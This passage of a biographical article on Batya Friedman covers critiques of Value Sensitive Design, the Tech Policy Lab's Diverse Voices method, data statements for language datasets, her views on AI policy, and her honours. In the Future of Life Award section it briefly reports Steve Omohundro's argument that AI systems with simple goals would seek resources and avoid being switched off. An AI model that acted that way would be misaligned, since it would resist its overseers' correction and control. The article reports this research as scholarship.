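The objection about ethical theory is harder to meet. In *What Values in Design?* (2011), the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that VSD gives designers no way to tell moral values from preferences and whims. Suppose most householders on a street want their doorbell cameras to flag anyone who looks out of place. The householders consider this feature important, but building it would be wrong. A designer using VSD would notice the harm to passers-by, but the method doesn't establish that this harm should outweigh what the householders want. Anders Albrechtslund had warned in 2007 that without a commitment to an ethical theory, people could use VSD to support Nazi values.

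Friedman and Kahn wrote in 2003 that different kinds of theory support different values. Not deceiving people is an obligation, whereas warmth and friendliness are virtues that make someone a better person. This distinction gives obligations some priority but doesn't help when two obligations conflict. Friedman's later definition of human values adds "a focus on ethics and morality", which in principle rules out mere whims but provides no test for identifying them.

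Hendry, Friedman and Ballard gave a fuller account of what kind of method VSD is in *Value sensitive design as a formative framework* (2021). They call it "formative" because it guides designers and sets some limits without prescribing steps. They divide it into theory, practice and commitments that connect the two. One theoretical claim, for example, is that technology affects indirect as well as direct stakeholders. The corresponding commitment is that designers must address the interests of both, and in practice they might use the stakeholder cards to do so. Experience can also change the theory. For instance, discussion of systemic racism in the United States led the lab to consider stakeholders' identities as well as their roles.

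This is a good answer to anyone who thinks VSD is a rigid checklist, but a much weaker answer to Manders-Huits's objection, because a commitment to address everyone's interests leaves open whose should prevail. Hendry and colleagues do not cite Le Dantec, Borning and Muller, or Manders-Huits, though she did attend a five-day workshop on the future of VSD that Friedman, Hendry and three others organised in Leiden in 2016. The objection persists in later work on health technology. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists among VSD's main problems that it takes what stakeholders value as a guide without asking whether they ought to value it, and that it cannot justify trade-offs. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* makes a similar complaint.

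Adopting a single ethical theory would not settle the matter either, because philosophers disagree about which one is right and a design team is unlikely to resolve that disagreement. Some researchers choose a theory to suit the project. Aimee van Wynsberghe, a former visiting scholar at the lab, used care ethics, which emphasises relationships and responsibilities, for robots in health care. Others can follow the UrbanSim team and state which values they built in and why, so that critics at least know what they are objecting to.

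## How did she turn to technology policy and AI, and where does her career stand now?

For most of her career Friedman worked on methods for people who design technology. She came to see laws and official guidelines as things people design too, since they also shape how technology affects people. In a 2023 podcast interview with Justin Hendrix, *What Are We Building, and Why?*, she said that in VSD "we view policy as a form of technology". She argued that working on the technology and the rules together gives designers more options. For instance, the maker of a doorbell camera can narrow its field of view, while a legislature limits how long any company may keep the recordings. The law also applies to manufacturers who have no interest in VSD.

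### A deliberately small lab

In September 2013 Friedman founded the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington with Ryan Calo, a law professor, and Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer security researcher. It aims to bring technologists and policymakers together and help produce "wiser, more inclusive tech policy". The three ran it as equals for its first ten years, each representing a different school of the university.

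Friedman and her colleagues kept the Tech Policy Lab small on purpose. Its guiding principle is "Small is beautiful," according to the lab's *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025). Friedman said that other research centres often measure success by staff and budget, and that she and her colleagues did not want to become administrators. "We've got our hands in the dirt," she said in the lab's *Welcome Aylin Caliskan as new TPL co-director* (2024). However, a small group has little capacity to check, years later, whether the tools it gave away did any good.

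One of those tools, the Security Cards, dates from the lab's first year. Friedman, Kohno and Tamara Denning, then a computer science student, made the cards to help people think of ways someone might attack a computer system. They cover an attacker's motives, resources and methods, and the effect of an attack on people. A team designing a doorbell camera would probably think of a burglar who wants to know when the house is empty. The cards might also lead the team to consider a former partner who still has the password and needs no technical skill. VSD's usual questions about stakeholders concern people whose interests deserve protection, so designers who ask them can still overlook people who mean harm.

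### Diverse Voices

The lab developed Diverse Voices in 2015 because the people who write technology policy often overlook groups that the policy will affect. Lassana Magassa, Meg Young and Friedman published a how-to guide in 2017. The method has five main steps:

1. The authors of a policy document produce a polished draft.
2. The organisers identify under-represented groups that the policy could affect.
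3. They recruit a panel from each group. The lab calls the panellists "experiential experts" because their knowledge comes from their own lives.
4. Each panel has a short discussion of the technology, then comments on the wording of the draft.
5. The organisers report the comments to the authors, who revise the document before it becomes final.

The panels see a finished draft because, as Friedman puts it, what matters in the end is the words on the page. Busy people can also comment on a specific sentence in one meeting, whereas sitting on a drafting committee could take months. But by the time a panel meets, the authors have chosen the subject and the main proposals. A panel can improve a policy on automated parole decisions more easily than it can persuade the authors that parole decisions shouldn't be automated.

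The lab tried the method on its own white paper about augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a person's view of the world, and on a strategy document about automated vehicles. The best evidence for the method comes from a later project with Washington State's courts. A committee had updated the state's Access to Justice Technology Principles, which govern how courts use technology and give people access to it. The committee thought it had done a good job but worried that it had not heard from enough kinds of people, so it asked Friedman's lab for help.

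The lab held panels with immigrants, people from rural areas, people who had been in prison, and legal professionals. Friedman described the result in the StarTalk podcast episode *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*. Panellists told the researchers that if a court was going to deny them parole, and they would miss a child's 13th birthday, they wanted a human being, not an AI, to look them in the eye and say so.

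In response, the committee added two principles, one preserving human touch and the other protecting access to the courts in people's own languages. The Washington State Supreme Court approved the new principles. The committee might have thought of them eventually, but it believed its revision was nearly complete when it approached the lab, so the panels probably prompted the additions. The wording of the principles does not show whether people who come before the courts now get more human contact. Friedman said that many other states use Washington's principles as a model, though she did not name any.

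More than 200 people have trained in the method, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *10 Years of Impact* (2025), and a researcher from the lab worked with the Mexican consulate on using it for outreach. This shows interest beyond the university, but some of those trained may never run a panel.

### Data statements

Friedman's main technical contribution to AI is the data statement, a structured description of whose language a dataset contains and how the dataset's creators collected and labelled it. She developed the idea with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they published it in 2018 as *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. Natural language processing is the branch of computing that deals with human language, including translation and speech recognition.

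Systems of this kind learn from large collections of text or speech. If most of the speakers in a collection are middle-aged Americans, a speech recogniser trained on it may misunderstand Scottish teenagers. Systems can also absorb prejudice, as in a program Bender and Friedman cite that rated reviews of Mexican restaurants lower than their star ratings justified, because the web text it learned from often put "Mexican" near negative words. A developer who knows nothing about where the data came from will have trouble predicting either problem. In the terms Friedman worked out with Nissenbaum in the 1990s, the restaurant program had preexisting bias, and the speech recogniser would show emergent bias when a new population began to use it.

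The original schema, or list of fields, has nine parts.

| Field | What the creators of the dataset describe |
|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Which texts they chose, and why |
| Language variety | The language and dialect, such as English as spoken in Australia |
| Speaker demographic | The age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of the people who spoke or wrote |
| Annotator demographic | The same details for the people who labelled the data, and their relevant training |
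| Speech situation | When and where people spoke or wrote, for whom, and whether they planned their words |
| Text characteristics | The genre and topic |
| Recording quality | Any equipment or conditions that affected a recording |
| Other | Anything else that matters for this dataset |
| Provenance appendix | Data statements for any older datasets it includes |

The annotators have their own field because a label is often a judgement. One person may call a joke about women sexist while another sees nothing wrong with it, and a program trained on their labels will learn whichever view prevailed.

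Bender and Friedman show this with a set of tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had collected to train programs that detect hate speech. In their data statement, they explain that Waseem and Hovy found tweets by searching for contentious terms, so the collection does not represent Twitter as a whole. It includes at least American and Australian English. Nobody had asked the people who wrote the tweets about themselves, so Bender and Friedman could only estimate that these people were adults and mostly white.

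Much more was known about some of the annotators. One group was made up of ordinary online workers, and the other of experts whom Waseem had chosen for their understanding of feminism and racism, most of them women and white Europeans. A company that wanted to filter posts by Black American teenagers could see from this description that it had no good reason to trust the dataset for that purpose. It could then test the dataset first or look for another, though the description would not make the dataset itself any better.

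Bender and Friedman's other worked example was the archive of interviews from the Rwanda tribunal. Friedman had led that project, so the information was much easier to obtain. The contrast is a good argument for writing a data statement while collecting the data, when researchers can still ask the speakers who they are.

They proposed a full version to accompany each dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words for papers that use it. The schema suits some datasets much better than others. A team that records 50 speakers can describe them all, but a company that trains a model on billions of web pages can, for most fields, only say where the pages came from and admit what it does not know. Detailed descriptions can also threaten privacy, since a small dataset's list of ages and ethnicities may identify the people in it.

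In 2020 the Tech Policy Lab organised a workshop on data statements at a conference for people who build language datasets. The workshop led to a second version of the schema in 2021, with a guide to writing the statements. The new version added an executive summary and fields for the dataset's limitations, data processing, and any ethical review. Angelina McMillan-Major, a linguistics student in the lab, described the work with Bender and Friedman in *Data Statements: From Technical Concept to Community Practice* (2023). They presented the work partly as a way to develop a technical tool and a profession's habits together. The lab published a guide to a third version in 2024.

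The revisions show that the inventors kept improving data statements with help from likely users, but they are weak evidence of adoption, since the lab itself ran the workshop and wrote the guides. The influence of data statements is also hard to separate from that of "datasheets for datasets", a similar proposal that Timnit Gebru and colleagues made in 2018 for all kinds of data.

The link between VSD as a whole and the AI industry is better documented. Friedman told Hendrix that Microsoft had acknowledged drawing heavily on VSD for its responsible AI impact assessments, in which teams examine how a system might affect people. Stephanie Ballard, a former student of Friedman's who worked on Diverse Voices, is now a director in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. However, Friedman cited the assessments as evidence of her own impact, and an assessment can adopt VSD's vocabulary without changing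 many products.

### What she says about AI

Friedman's fullest public comments on AI are in the Hendrix interview. She wants to hold engineers accountable for biases that their profession already understands. Suppose a database lists people who need an organ transplant in alphabetical order, and the screen fits only 20 names. Staff will tend to stop looking once they find a match, so patients whose names begin with Z are at a disadvantage. Friedman said that a designer might not have realised this thirty years ago, but that an engineer who built such a system today would be negligent.

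She compared this with building for earthquakes. If the best methods can produce a building that survives a magnitude 6 earthquake, engineers are to blame when theirs collapses in a magnitude 3. If it collapses in a magnitude 9, which nobody knows how to build for, the collapse is a tragedy, but the engineers were not negligent.

This standard is lenient towards new technology. Friedman also said that methods for finding bias early were "at the very beginning", so an AI developer could often argue that nobody knew any better. She responds that developers remain responsible after release, just as engineers inspect a bridge every year for new cracks. She also wants indirect stakeholders to have non-technical ways to report harm.

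She raised a different concern about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. If people use them for many everyday tasks, she said, the models begin to structure people's language and, through it, their thought. Children who grow up with the same few systems in every country might absorb similar ways of thinking, and other ways might disappear. She gave no evidence that this was happening, and the outcome will depend partly on how companies design the models, which can also help people write in many languages and styles. But a test for unfair treatment of particular groups would not detect the problem, because it could affect everyone equally.

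Friedman also objected to AI's use of physical resources. The "cloud" consists of servers that need minerals, electricity and often water for cooling, and that wear out after some years. She recalled asking nuclear engineers, when she was an undergraduate, what they would do with the waste. They told her that people had just landed on the moon and would solve the waste problem within ten years. Decades later, the waste is still there. The comparison is imperfect, since a data centre can switch to cleaner electricity while nuclear waste stays dangerous for millennia. Her main point was that a society should not come to depend on a technology before solving problems that its builders already know about.

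Friedman's argument for regulation also rests partly on what she called a "temporal mismatch" between how fast people can spread a digital product and how fast they can think about its consequences. Someone with an idea in the afternoon can release a product by seven the next morning, and thousands of people may be using it by five that evening. Printing presses and other physical inventions took longer to spread, which gave people time to consider them. Since people may not be able to become wise any faster, she suggested using regulation to slow the spread of new technology "in a substantial way".

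Her example fits an app better than a large AI model, which takes months and a lot of money to develop. But a company with many existing users can release a finished model to them almost at once, so the mismatch applies to AI models too. Deciding which products to slow down is harder, because a delay also postpones their benefits. Friedman said she did not know what rules of thumb regulators should use.

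On StarTalk, the host, astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, asked Friedman how she could trust the values of her own time, given that inventors in the American South 170 years ago might have thought it ethical to get more work out of enslaved people. She replied that no ethical theory covers every case, so VSD leaves room for theory without prescribing one. But it does require designers to treat the people doing the labour as legitimate stakeholders, with no less power in the process than those who profit from that labour. This is a good reply, but it also shows that VSD is less neutral than it may sound, since a slaveholder would have rejected that requirement on moral grounds.

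In the same conversation she said she now prefers to speak of "tensions" between values rather than trade-offs, because people who expect a trade-off stop looking for better solutions. That is useful advice early in a project, but if the search fails, somebody still has to choose, and calling the conflict a tension does not help with that.

Friedman has also used less academic formats. She co-hosted *On the Steppe*, a radio series about designing and using technology wisely, which began in 2021. The lab brought together people from several continents in 2016 and 2018, and their discussions of AI and culture led to *Telling Stories* (2020), a book of 19 short pieces of fiction.

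In the Hendrix interview and her part of the StarTalk episode, Friedman does not discuss AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or the possibility that AI could cause a global catastrophe. She has made no known public statement on either subject, and her views on them cannot be inferred from her concerns about bias, culture and the environment.

### Honours

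| Date | Honour |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Social Impact Award from SIGCHI, the ACM's group for human-computer interaction |
| 7 February 2013 | University Faculty Lecture at Washington, for which the university had selected her in 2012 |
| 2019 | Election to the CHI Academy, which recognises leaders in HCI |
| 2020 | Honorary doctorate from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands |
| January 2022 | Announcement that she was an ACM Fellow, in the class of 2021 |
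| December 2024 | Future of Life Award |

Friedman was the University of Washington's faculty lecturer for 2012-13. The award came with $5,000 and honours work that has had a substantial effect on a profession and perhaps on society, according to the UW Information School's *Batya Friedman named 2012-13 University Faculty Lecturer*. She titled her lecture "The Shape of Being: Technology Design, Human Values, and the Future".

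The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave its Future of Life Award to Friedman, the philosopher James Moor and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for "laying the foundations of modern computer ethics and AI safety". The award goes to people whose work benefited the world but received too little recognition, and each winner receives $50,000. Moor, who had died before the award was made, helped to define computer ethics. Omohundro had argued that AI systems with quite simple goals would try to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

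Emilia Javorsky, the Future of Life Institute's director of futures, traced current debates about aligning technology with human values to all three award winners. In her statement for the institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024), Friedman spoke of technology that supports human flourishing and did not mention alignment or AI safety. The award therefore shows that a prominent AI safety organisation values her work, but it is weaker evidence of what she thinks of that organisation's work.

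### Leaving the university

By early 2024 Friedman had been planning her departure from the university for a few years. She and her co-directors chose Aylin Caliskan, an assistant professor at the Information School, to replace her at the Tech Policy Lab. Caliskan studies bias in AI, and started after she noticed a fault in translation software. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", but the software consistently turned Turkish sentences into "he's a doctor" and "she's a nurse". She told Hendrix that when she looked for earlier research, the only relevant work she found was Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 article.

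Caliskan became co-director on 1 January 2024. Friedman planned to stay as a co-director and mentor until the end of that summer, and by February 2025 the lab was calling her "Co-Director emeritus". It is less clear when she became a professor emerita, a title for retired professors. The lab's ten-year report of June 2025 lists her as a professor in the Information School, while its summary of that October lists her as emerita. The change may have come earlier, since staff lists are often out of date.

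She still directs the VSD Lab with Hendry, and MIT Press published the second edition of their book in 2026. About 40% of the material is new, according to the lab. The book now covers 22 methods, and the five additions include the Security Cards, Diverse Voices and data statements. It also has new chapters or sections on bias in computing, technology policy, and the materials that technology consumes, as well as eight practical exercises for classes and design teams.

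The exercises respond to a difficulty Friedman described in the Tech Policy Lab's *Podcast explores value sensitive design with its creators* (2026). Engineers often tell her that they are not moral philosophers, do not know what is right, and have little time to find out. She and Hendry therefore wanted tools that engineers could use quickly and with confidence, even if the resulting systems were better but not perfect. Hendry suggested that a team first agree on working definitions of the values it cares about.
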